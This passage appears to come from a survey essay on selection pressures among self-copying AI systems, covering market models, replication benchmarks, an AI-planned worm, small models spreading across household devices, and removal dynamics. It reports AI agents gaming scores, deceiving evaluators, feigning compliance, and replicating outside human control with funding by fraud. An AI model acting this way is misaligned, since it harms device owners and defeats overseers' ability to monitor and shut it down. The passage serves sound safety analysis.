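| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| Copies per machine | 1 | 1 |
| Consumer goods in total | 1 | 0 |

A market equilibrium is a set of prices at which firms buy every machine, use all the electricity, and make no profit, since profits would attract new firms. In the efficient economy, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of goods can each cost 1. A firm then spends 2 on its machine and electricity, and earns 2 by selling one copy and one unit of goods.

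Ely and Szentes test whether each equilibrium is stable by supposing that a copying error gives a different h to a few machines, too few to affect prices. The equilibrium is unstable if some such mutant multiplies faster than the ordinary machines. Ordinary machines replace themselves one for one, so a mutant spreads if it leaves more than one descendant per generation.

### Machines that buyers can read, and machines they cannot

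If buyers understand the software perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price. Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm with a machine whose h is 1.5 could run it on one unit of electricity, which costs 1, and get 1.5 worthless copies and 0.5 units of goods. It would lose 0.5, and no other amount of electricity would be profitable, so the firm leaves the machine unplugged. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these make the efficient economy stable. The market then works somewhat like Avida, where organisms could not cheat the test that earned them processor time.

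The theorem proves that a stable efficient equilibrium exists under transparency, but not that a market would settle on the prices that protect it. If every type of machine sold for 1, the firm would break even on the mutant, with 1.5 from copies and 0.5 from goods, and the mutant would spread. These prices and the protective ones are both consistent with the efficient equilibrium, because nobody trades mutants there.

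If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. In the efficient economy, a mutant with an h of 1.5 makes 1.5 copies, so its numbers grow by half each generation. Only the machines-only economy is a stable equilibrium, because there a third of a unit of electricity yields just enough output for one copy, so no mutant can outgrow the rest.

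In the machines-only economy, machines and electricity are both worth nothing and people have nothing to consume, yet people keep supplying all their electricity because the model fixes the supply. Real owners would probably cut the power much earlier. Ely and Szentes show that small departures from efficiency spread and that only the machines-only economy resists every mutant, but they don't trace a path from the efficient economy to the machines-only one.

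### A signal with a small error

The third case is the most realistic. Before buying a machine, everyone sees a signal of how many machines its maker produced:

signal = number of copies + X

X is a random error between −a and a, where a is the largest possible error, not the a in w = a/t. G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, and g is the error's density, which gives the relative likelihood of different values of the error.

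An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its signal can fall anywhere from 1 − a to 1 + a. In equilibrium all machines are ordinary, so buyers have no reason to pay less for a machine anywhere in that range. Only a signal outside it gives a mutant away. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the mutant, which is that all its copies are lost whenever this happens. The argument then takes four steps:

1. A mutant that makes h copies, with h above 1, stays in the range if its error is no more than 1 + a − h. The probability of this is G(1 + a − h).
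2. Its growth per generation is therefore at least h G(1 + a − h). At h = 1 this equals 1, the growth of an ordinary machine.
3. As h rises, the bound changes at a rate of G(1 + a − h) − h g(1 + a − h). The first term is the gain from additional copies, and the second is the loss from additional detection.
4. At h = 1 the rate is 1 − g(a). Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it has to fall to zero at the largest possible error. The rate is then 1, and a mutant with h slightly above 1 grows faster than ordinary machines.

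A small mutant gains in proportion to its extra copies, while its risk of detection at first rises much more slowly. The efficient economy is therefore unstable for any positive a. The machines-only economy is stable for the same reason as before, and it is again the only stable equilibrium.

A triangular error, most often near zero and steadily rarer toward ±a, shows how large the effect is. The probability of detection is then (h − 1)²/(2a²), at least for h up to 1 + a. If a is 0.1, so that the signal can be off by up to 10% of an ordinary machine's copying, the bound is

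growth = h × [1 − 50(h − 1)²]

The best mutant has an h of about 1.01. It makes 1% more copies than an ordinary machine but loses about half of that advantage to detection, so it gains about 0.5% per generation. At that rate, its share would take about 140 generations to double and almost 1,900 to grow from one machine in a million to one in a hundred.

When the largest error, a, is small, the best mutant's gain is roughly a²/2. Cutting a to 0.01 would reduce the gain to about 0.005% and lengthen the doubling time to nearly 14,000 generations. In this model, a more precise signal can't stop the mutant, but it can slow its spread enough to give people a long time to notice falling consumption and change the rules.

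### The edge of the error distribution

The last step of the proof depends on the error's density at the edge of its range. Suppose all errors between −a and a are equally likely. The density is then 1/(2a) up to the edge and zero beyond it, so it is not continuous and the theorem does not cover it. The rate at h = 1 becomes 1 − 1/(2a), which is negative whenever a is below 0.5. The table compares the two kinds of error for a = 0.1, assuming that detected machines leave no descendants.

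| Copies made (h) | Detected, triangular error | Growth, triangular error | Detected, uniform error | Growth, uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | +0.37% | 2.5% | −2.0% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.50% | 5% | −4.1% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% | 10% | −8.2% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% | 25% | −21.3% |

With uniform errors, every self-promoting mutant shrinks and the efficient economy is stable. The continuous case is more natural, because real measurement errors seldom stop abruptly at a maximum. The average of two independent uniform errors has a triangular distribution over the same range, so an inspector who took two readings of each machine and published only the average would make a stable economy unstable, even though the average is more accurate.

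This happens because buyers respond only to readings that an ordinary machine could never produce. Ely and Szentes also allow errors with no maximum, such as those that follow a bell curve, so an ordinary machine could produce any reading. A machine that made two copies could then give a reading a thousand standard deviations too high and still sell at full price, because buyers are certain that every machine is ordinary. Buyers who thought mutants even slightly possible would become suspicious at much lower readings.

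A stricter rule changes the outcome. Suppose, with the triangular error and a = 0.1, that an inspector scraps all copies from any machine whose reading is above 1.095, even though ordinary machines sometimes give such readings. A machine that makes 1.005 copies then just maintains its numbers. Machines that make 1 or 1.01 copies decline by about 0.1% per generation, and those that make 1.02 decline by 1.2%. Self-promotion therefore settles at about half a percent above replacement. However, the inspector scraps about 0.5% of copies, which in the example economy reduces people's consumer goods by about 0.5%.

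I think this is the most important qualification of the theorem. Noise prevents a market from restraining self-promotion if it gives every plausible machine the benefit of the doubt, but a fixed standard that tolerates some false alarms can hold self-promotion close to the efficient level. The market would not adopt such a standard by itself, because a buyer who believes all machines are ordinary gains nothing by refusing one with a high reading. A regulator or an insurer would have to impose it.

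### Audits, records and liability

More frequent inspection slows the best mutant's spread but does not stop it if the tolerant rule stays in place. Suppose inspectors take ten independent readings of each machine and scrap its copies if any reading is impossible. The rate at h = 1 is still 1, because each reading's chance of catching a very small mutant is still negligible. The best mutant's gain falls to about 0.05% per generation, and its doubling time rises to about 1,400 generations.

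Keeping records of whole lineages would help more. With the triangular error, the average of 150 readings has a standard error of about 0.003, so a lineage whose machines make 1.01 copies would average about three standard errors above an ordinary one. Inspectors could collect those readings from 150 machines in a single generation, but they would need to know which machines shared an ancestor and to act on the average.

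Existing AI markets already provide some of this information. Customers on OpenRouter choose models by name and pay different prices for them, and by using one copy of a model they learn something about the others. But although the name identifies a version of the software, customers can't learn from it everything that version does, and agents built on the same model can behave differently.

Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses the institutions that such records would need. It points out that markets among humans depend on legal identities and registration, which AI agents lack. One option is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for its actions. Another is to treat agents as legal persons with assets that a court could seize. Agents might also erase or falsify their records, and somebody has to decide whether one accidental breach should exclude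 an agent forever.

Liability could also change the result, because a firm presumably knows how many copies it has for sale. In the efficient economy, when a copy sells for as much as the goods it displaces, the firm loses nothing by selling extra copies. If it had to pay for the harm they cause, it might destroy them itself, and the mutant would lose its advantage. However, Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control. A 1% excess of copying might cause no visible harm for a hundred generations, so a lawsuit would be hard to bring.

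Inspection and penalties can also fail. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models people who can favor AI systems that have helped them, but checking which ones did so takes effort. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who skip the checking do better than those who do it, and checking dies out, which is a good reason to assign inspection to someone as a job. Penalties in the same model favor real compliance only within a range. If they are too weak, systems that put all their resources into replicating themselves still do best, but if they are too strong while evaluation is imperfect, systems can gain more by appearing to comply or by evading control.

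In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a Marginal Revolution post about the paper, Cowen suggested other changes. One was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This could limit how far self-promotion goes, but it would probably not stop the first mutants, because a machine that makes 1.01 copies has almost half its output left over to cover any added costs.

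Another suggestion was to offer the machines better contracts, because the draft's only response to a mutant was to destroy it if it was detected. A contract can influence a machine that adjusts its behavior to what it expects to earn, but each machine in Ely and Szentes has a fixed h, so the market can change the population only by changing which machines get copied.

### Machines that respond to prices or to one another

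The machines do adjust in a later model, from Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). Firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a score the owner doesn't care about, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the real problem. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and raising the score. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

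Prices limit how much capacity such agents divert, even though nobody identifies the bad ones. If agents at many software firms neglect useful work, the firms need fewer human engineers, and wages fall. Cheaper engineers make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit returns some capacity to it. Pinter also finds an opposing effect if neglected work makes an economy-wide accident more likely. Expected profits then fall while the value of the test score does not, so useful work becomes less attractive. The economy may then have two outcomes that look stable, one with little diverted capacity and one with a lot.

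To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity. These figures are guesses, and they are low largely because the language models assumed little diversion to begin with. When all firms spend more on verification through hidden tests, useful work expands and wages rise, which offsets part of the improvement. However, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises human welfare in the model.

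Market discipline restrains Pinter's agents, unlike the machines in Ely and Szentes, but only because Pinter's agents value profit. Pinter assumes this objective never changes. If agents could be copied with small errors in how much they value profit, selection might erode that restraint. Neither model covers this case.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, models an economy that humans play no part in managing and asks whether its AI agents could police one another. Each agent farms either hops or barley and must trade to make beer, which it can send to humans or invest in expanding its farm. An agent that gives half its beer to humans invests half as much as one that keeps everything, so selection favors agents that give less.

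Chassang tested several written rules in a simulation in which a language model made each agent's decisions. Agents that only shared soon gave way to selfish ones. Agents that also refused to trade with anyone who did not share lasted longer but eventually collapsed. The most durable were "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and exclude non-sharers only while they are a large enough majority. Principled enforcers lose many trades once they become rare, whereas pragmatic ones can survive a bad period and resume enforcement later.

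The agents in this economy can read one another's rules before trading, which Chassang calls a key assumption. Buyers in Ely and Szentes lack this transparency. If agents could disguise their rules slightly, small departures from sharing might spread among enforcers much as small mutants spread among ordinary machines.

### Equally productive machines

Every machine in Ely and Szentes turns electricity into output equally well, so the model is about the trade-off between usefulness and self-copying and isn't directly about intelligence. It is still relevant to the argument from scarce compute, which assumes that useful systems get more compute. Suppose somebody introduced a machine that made one copy of itself and three times the usual amount of goods. If buyers could not distinguish its copies from other machines, they would give them no additional electricity and the machine would not spread,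 while a machine with ordinary output that made 1.01 copies of itself would.

Skill could also matter if machines could influence the signal. A machine that concealed 0.05 copies from every reading could make 1.05 copies and look like an ordinary one. It would gain 5% per generation and double its share in about 14 generations, ten times as fast as the best mutant that can't conceal anything. If concealment took intelligence, this market would reward the kind of intelligence used for deception.

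In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris does let capability vary. A system's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success at deceiving its human evaluators. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has some chance of starting a line of descendants like itself, the population converges on the fittest systems it can reach, which are both capable and deceptive. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment, which should reduce the reward for deception. But the signal in Ely and Szentes is already objective, since it measures how many copies a machine makes, and a small error in it still lets mutants spread when buyers accept every reading that an ordinary machine could give.

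## Compute taken without payment, 2025 to 2026

In all these markets and models, somebody decides which replicators get compute, even if they judge badly. But many computers run for years without anyone checking what they are doing, and a replicator that gets onto one doesn't have to be useful to the machine's owner. The second premise of the argument from scarce compute, that owners watch their machines and charge for them, is false for these computers.

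Simple programs have taken other people's computing power for decades. The Slammer worm, which spread in January 2003, was 376 bytes long and did nothing but copy itself. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak and found that the number of infected servers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached at least 75,000. Coin-mining malware makes other people's computers earn cryptocurrency for its operators. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint described one such network, Smominru, that controlled more than 526,000 Windows machines and had earned up to $3.6 million. Both programs exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, on machines whose owners had not installed the fix.

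Slammer is about as close as computing has come to the fast copiers in the original inference, but it could enter through only one flaw, and it stayed only in memory, so restarting a server removed it. An AI system might find another way in when the first one closed, but it is also vastly larger than Slammer, which was 376 bytes.

### Copying is the easy part

An AI system needs little skill to copy itself if nobody tries to stop it. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* describes an experiment at Fudan University with two open-weight models, both weaker than the best models of the time. Each tried to start a running copy of itself on a separate file system. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%.

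In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested a fuller set of skills, in four areas:

1. Obtaining resources, such as money and compute.
2. Getting a model's weights, the numbers that define it, out of the systems that hold them.
3. Installing a working copy on new compute.
4. Keeping the copy running there for a long time.

RepliBench tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 7% chance on each independent attempt would pass slightly more than half the time. This scoring is fair for a replicator that can fail unnoticed, but it overstates the chance of success where one failed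 attempt alerts somebody.

The models could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread, and get model weights past simple security. They struggled to pass companies' identity checks on new customers and to set up copies that lasted. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, but that the ability could soon emerge. At the end of 2025 the institute reported that two newer models had passed 60% on its replication tests, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

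The identity checks are evidence for the premise about owners, since the models did worse where someone was checking. A replicator that takes over other people's machines avoids those checks. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a 2026 prototype worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that uses the machines it compromises to run the language model that plans its next move. The worm found a weakness in about 80% of cases, exploited about 53% of those weaknesses, and copied itself after 88% of those exploits, using ready-made tools for the copying. Its overall success rate was therefore about 37%.

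A low success rate matters less when a replicator's copies keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 37% chance of success, at least one in five would succeed about 90% of the time. But a target that resists one copy will probably resist the next, so the real figure would be lower.

The prototype's model needs a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Weaker devices can still carry the worm, but they send their queries to compromised machines with suitable chips, according to an overview by CleverHans, the researchers' own site. Every copy of the worm therefore depends on a minority of powerful machines, the ones owners are most likely to monitor.

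### A language model on fifteen television boxes

A replicator that didn't need powerful machines would be harder to stop. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect such a replicator to be slow, doubling its copies every few days. At one doubling every two days, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about a month, compared with a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial rate.

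The experiments tested parts of the process separately. In one, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. This ability to adapt to different hardware is the main advantage over ordinary malware, which programmers have to prepare for each kind of device.

Another experiment tested whether such devices can run a useful model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which each had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55. No single box could hold the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026), so a 500-word message would take about half an hour.

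The 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which would sell for half a cent at the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash in the OpenRouter study. If each box draws 5 watts, the electricity costs roughly 25 cents a day. An agent that had to pay for its own compute would go bankrupt on these devices, but a replicator that leaves the bill to the householder can ignore the price. Its w = a/t still depends on how much compute a copy needs, but not on what that compute would cost to buy.

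The third experiment came closest to the full process. The researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, placed a worm on one, and told it to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

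Small differences in reliability matter more when a task has many steps. If copying takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten in 35% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes them in 82%. A modest improvement in small models could therefore turn occasional copying into regular copying. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, though they call the estimate rough.

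Small models also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes are inherited, so they can evolve, and they may reduce the need for intelligence. Once the notes cover the common devices, a variant that kept them but ran a smaller model might spread faster on those devices than one that could work everything out from scratch. Similarly, Avida organisms lost their code for logic operations when those operations were no longer rewarded. The larger model would keep its advantage only where devices were unfamiliar or kept changing.

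### What the tests left out

The target machines in the network test accepted connections without a login. The Dispute Index notes that the researchers therefore treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, so the test did not include a replicator that ran entirely on the machines it had taken.

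Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the programs and that they had told the programs to spread. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in capability.

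Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model sustaining itself on household devices. The instruction to spread is a weaker objection, because a criminal could give the same instruction, and selection would favor copies that kept following it. The test's use of a separate server is a more serious problem. A model running at 0.39 tokens per second on 15 boxes might take weeks to do what the server did, and someone could unplug any of the boxes in the meantime.

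### Replicators that leave the model behind

A replicator can avoid this problem by not carrying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post by the AI safety writer eggsyntax, is about agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that lets a language model act on a computer over long periods. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one such agent from another. The program is free to download and the agent uses a model rented from an AI company, so the agent can reproduce by copying its text files to another server and starting the program there.

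The table compares this with other kinds of replicator. Upload times assume a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. The last row assumes a model with 5 trillion parameters, the size Nolan gives for some leading models, stored at one byte per parameter.

| Replicator | Size of what it copies | Upload time | What it needs in order to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | Under a millisecond | Nothing, because it doesn't |
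| Personality replicator | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | A rented model |
| Small model (26 billion parameters at half a byte each) | 13 gigabytes | 3 hours | About 15 television boxes, or one good graphics card |
| Leading model | 5 terabytes | 46 days | About 64 H100 chips |

Data centers have much faster connections, and a replicator based on a public model can download the weights again instead of sending them. Even so, the heaviest replicator needs hardware that rents for about $175 an hour at October H100 prices.

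Eggsyntax expects light and heavy replicators to occupy different niches. A system able to steal or download a capable model and run it would usually do better with its own model, because no company could cut off its access. But some places would support a light replicator and not a heavy one, such as a free or very cheap server with no advanced chip. The light replicator is less independent, because AI companies can block its requests, hosting services can close its servers, and banks can freeze its money.

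A commenter on the post predicts that the light replicators will be "very r-selected", a term from ecology for species that produce many offspring and invest little in each. An agent with enough cryptocurrency to buy 500 million tokens could give it all to one copy, or split it among 100 copies so that each could buy 5 million. The commenter prefers 100 copies because today's agents easily lose control of their money, and one theft would then ruin only one copy.

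Making 100 poorly funded copies produces more survivors on average than making one well-funded copy whenever each poorly funded copy has more than a hundredth of the well-funded copy's chance of becoming self-supporting. If the chances are 60% for the well-funded copy and 5% for each poorly funded one, the single copy yields an average of 0.6 survivors and the 100 copies yield 5. If a copy must complete a long project that uses 50 million tokens before it can start earning, all 100 poorly funded copies fail and the single copy is the better investment. Easy ways to make money, such as simple scams, would therefore favor systems that copy themselves quickly, while difficult work would favor those that make fewer copies with more resources.

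It is uncertain how soon this might happen. Another commenter, who runs an OpenClaw agent for research, says it is expensive and passive and keeps asking for permission. In the same discussion, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from personality replicators in 2026 below 20%, mainly because only a few companies then sold models good enough to run one, and those companies could intervene.

### Growth after removal

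So far the formula for fitness has counted only new copies. Replicators on stolen compute also face people who delete them, so their growth rate is

r = b − d

Here b is the number of new copies each copy makes per day, and d is the fraction of copies that people remove per day. If a variant doubles every T days when nobody removes copies, its b is ln(2)/T, or about 0.693/T.

Suppose a fast variant doubles every 2 days and a slow one every 4. The fast one causes so much traffic that defenders remove 30% of its copies each day, compared with 5% of the slow one's. If each starts with 100 copies, their numbers change as follows.

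| | Fast variant | Slow variant |
|---|---|---|
| New copies per copy per day (b) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Removal per day (d) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Growth rate (r) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Copies after 30 days without removal | 3.3 million | 18,000 |
| Copies after 30 days with removal | 400 | 4,000 |

The fast variant wins easily if defenders remove no copies. When they do remove copies, the slow variant is ten times as common as the fast one after a month, but only because defenders remove the fast one more often. If they removed 20% of each, the fast variant would still grow by 0.15 a day while the slow one declined, as in a chemostat with a high dilution rate.

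Devices also run out. If each device can hold one replicator, a copy makes new ones at a rate of b times f, where f is the share of vulnerable devices that are still free. It stops growing when bf equals d, so its break-even share is

f* = d/b

The variant with the lower f* displaces the other, like the species with the lower R* in a chemostat. If defenders remove 15% of the fast variant a day instead of 30%, its growth rate when all devices are free is 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the slow variant. But its f* is also higher, at 43% compared with 29%. The fast variant therefore leads early on, and the slow one takes over as the devices fill up, as long as neither can evict the other.

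A more capable model can raise b by working on unfamiliar devices and lower d by avoiding notice. But a larger model takes longer to set up and puts more load on its host. If it can use twice as many devices but takes twice as long to copy itself, its b is no higher. A replicator can also have a low d without being capable if it runs on a television box that nobody inspects.

To eliminate a variant, defenders have to remove copies faster than it makes new ones (d above b), so the average copy must last less than about 1.4 times the doubling time. For a variant that doubles every four days, that is under six days. People keep household devices for years, often without updates, so removal at that rate would probably require manufacturers or internet providers to act on millions of devices at once. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes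 Anthropic's advice to make devices more secure but also to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

Stopping a removal early can also do harm. Like Müller and colleagues, the commenter who predicted r-selection compares this to antibiotic resistance, and advises against any removal that is unlikely to reach every copy in a niche. Emotet, a large malware operation, recovered for a different reason. Police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year, as eggsyntax recounts. People had rebuilt it, which would be unnecessary for a replicator that could rebuild itself.

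### Can rogue systems be kept off advanced chips?

Household devices limit how capable a replicator can be, so it matters whether one could also get many advanced chips. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2024 analysis, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale outside human control. METR considered the possibility that they might pay for chips through fraud. Its staff disagreed about whether such agents could reach the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s.

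At $2.74 an hour each, 10,000 H100s would rent for about $240 million a year. Americans reported losing about $2.9 billion to business email fraud in 2023, so an operation would need to steal about 8% of that amount to cover the rent. That is a lot for one group of criminals, but not obviously impossible for thousands of agents working at once.

People who think rogue systems could be shut out concede that fraud is hard to stop but argue that compute purchases are easier to block. Large customers are few, and governments could track advanced chips from the factory onward, as they track nuclear material. An operation also becomes easier to detect as it grows. Legitimate companies have far more chips and would use them to compete with the rogue systems and hunt for them.

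Their opponents reply that many chips are already in private hands and that nobody keeps a register of them. One participant in an online debate on the question reported renting 24 H100s without an identity check. Gaming cards can run smaller models, and some countries would enforce the rules loosely. An operation divided into hundreds of independent groups could also survive the loss of most of them, as some insurgencies and hacker networks have.

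The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A leading defender of the second view expects that the world could deny rogue systems most of its advanced chips, and does not predict that they would ever hold 5% of the total, but argues that they would be hard to eliminate completely. If both sides are right, capable replicators could persist outside human control while their share of the world's compute shrank, which is Bostrom's second sense of "outcompeted".

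Rising chip prices may widen this gap. Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Clark reports, expects compute to become much more expensive as AI systems learn to earn more with it. He calculates that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's work should rent for over $250,000 a year. An owner would guard that chip closely, but nobody has the same reason to guard a $55 television box. Unguarded compute is therefore likely to remain the kind that favors small, efficient models with just enough skill to move to the next device.

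## Language models and programs evolved on a compute budget, 2026

A worm that carries a model's weights from one device to the next puts the same model on every device. This meets two of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, retention and differential fitness, but exact copying produces no new variation. If ten different models were spreading this way, the best spreader would become the most common, and the mix of models would then stay the same until somebody released an eleventh. Only the notes and text files passed on with a model could still evolve.

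In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze, an artificial-life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested very small language models that reproduce by training their offspring, which introduces errors. The rewards differed between runs, so the results show how several allocation rules affect such models.

### A model that writes its own trainer

A program outside the model, which Hintze calls the box, runs the life cycle:

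1. The box prompts the model with the phrase "Let there be life!", and the model replies with a string of text, its genome.
2. The box runs the genome as Python code, which builds a new, untrained model.
3. The code trains the new model to recite the genome.
4. The box prompts the new model with the same phrase, and the cycle repeats.

A language model samples each character from a probability distribution, so it occasionally picks a wrong one. These errors are the mutations, and a child that trains on an altered genome learns to output the altered version. The box prevents organisms from reading their parents' files, so they can't copy the weights.

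The first organism had about 1.2 million parameters. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of its 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any typing error breaks a computer program. One, for example, misspelled the name of the file where the box looks for the finished model.

Hintze therefore built a second organism with 48 additional lines, called genes, that control settings such as the model's size and how much each training step changes it. An error in a gene shifts a setting slightly and leaves the program working. The new organism had only about 27,000 parameters. Hintze deliberately made it bad at copying, and about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

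### Forty TFLOP for every organism

Hintze gave each of 100 organisms the same budget of 40 TFLOP, where one TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. An organism's own training uses C of the budget, and each offspring costs 1 TFLOP, so

number of offspring = 40 − C, rounded down

The box pools all the offspring and draws 100 at random for the next generation, so offspring that don't work can take up places.

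Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population nearly failed, with only 7 to 12 working organisms in each of the first three generations after the start. Two mutations accounted for the recovery. Each deleted a line break, which fused two genes into one unreadable line and disabled both.

| Organism | Training cost (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies |
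|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the model larger and increased the compute needed to train it, so it left three fewer offspring, but it spread because six times as many of them were exact copies. Equal shares of compute had favored the programs that used the least compute in Tierra, but here they favored an organism that used more. One reason is that the budget rule rewards saving compute only weakly. Cutting the ancestor's training compute to zero would have raised its offspring from 24 to 40, while improving its accuracy from 5.5% to 92% multiplies its exact copies by about 17.

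An earlier run started from the same ancestor but drew parents in proportion to 1/C, so an organism that used half as much compute to train was twice as likely to become a parent. In generation 17, a mutant that had destroyed its genes and barely trained its model was drawn as the parent 99 times out of 100. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

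The mutant never made a working copy, so this was not a case of fast copying winning and then collapsing. The rule rewarded training with little compute whether or not the result worked. Under the budget rule, the same mutant could have left at most 39 broken offspring, and if each of its rivals had left 24, the pool would have held more than 2,000 others. The budget limits how much an organism can gain by using less compute for training, whereas 1/C has no upper limit.

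### Selection for cheap copies and selection for a skill

Populations were too expensive to run for hundreds of generations, so Hintze also followed single lineages, in which the best of a few children replaced the parent at each step. One rule rewarded accurate, cheap copying:

F = A²/C

Here A is the fraction of an organism's test offspring that work, and C is the average compute used in training. Under this rule, one lineage's training compute fell from 60 to 0.0026 TFLOP, a factor of more than 20,000. In the process, the lineage lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to what came before. Attention is central to what large language models can do, but reciting one fixed string requires only a table of which character goes in each position.

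The genome also contained a short story that the organism copied but never used. Two deletions shortened it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took less compute. This is compression selection acting on a language model, with much the same result as in Spiegelman's RNA.

A second lineage under the same rule carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and its model could answer questions about them, though correct answers earned no reward. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing the facts had mutated, and the model still answered 84 of the questions. Copying did not improve in this lineage. Although the two genomes differed, this result is a reason not to treat the 20,000-fold saving as typical.

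A third lineage was selected only for how well it caught small falling blocks and avoided large ones. Its sensors had a blind spot between them, so it had to remember what it had seen. It started with a score of 0.475, passed the best score possible without memory within 8 steps, and reached a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. At step 2, a mutation made training run to its maximum length in most organisms. This raised the compute needed for copying from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP, and the selection rule did not penalize the increase.

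The language model contributed little to this skill. A table of 64 letters in the genome determined the player's moves. The model output the table, and its training routine deliberately introduced errors into those letters. When Hintze applied the same selection procedure to the table alone, the table improved just as fast.

### Populations that stopped mutating

Hintze also let organisms inherit weights directly. Each model emitted a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random, and selection again favored block catching. At each of four mutation rates, 100 populations ran for up to 5,000 generations. Scores rose only from 50% to an average of 57 to 60%, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program rather than the table.

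At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but 12 survived because they stopped mutating. In all 12, a mutation had turned most of the instruction that changes the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. Organisms with this defect copied themselves exactly, so they had no broken children and took over. When Hintze gave a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, all 80 further populations died out.

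Organisms can't copy their DNA without some mutation, but a computer program can switch mutation off. A lineage that controls its own copying may therefore stop evolving, because selection favors exact copies. If that happened to an AI system spreading outside human control, competition would not gradually make its weights more capable. A system that copied its weights and then trained the copy further could avoid this limit. Hintze discussed this possibility but did not test it. Developers already do something similar when they publish finetunes of one another's models.

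### Copying a larger model by teaching it

The evolving models had to learn little more than their own genomes. To find out how much compute the method would need for a model with general knowledge, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, with 600 million parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which took on the order of 10^23 operations. A parent can't reproduce all that text, so it has to generate its own samples and train the child on them.

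| Text used to teach the child | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens | 2 days on a rented H200 chip, or 3 on a gaming card | About a third of the parent's lead over random guessing on seven benchmarks |
| 10 billion tokens (estimated) | 10 to 16 days | About two thirds of the parent's knowledge |

Renting the H200 for two days costs $100 to $200. Teaching a population of 100 children with 10 billion tokens each would occupy one gaming card for about four and a half years. By contrast, the weight file is about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a gigabit connection can transfer it in about ten seconds. Evolution needs variation, which copying the file does not produce, and teaching each child takes far too much compute for evolution to run at any useful speed.

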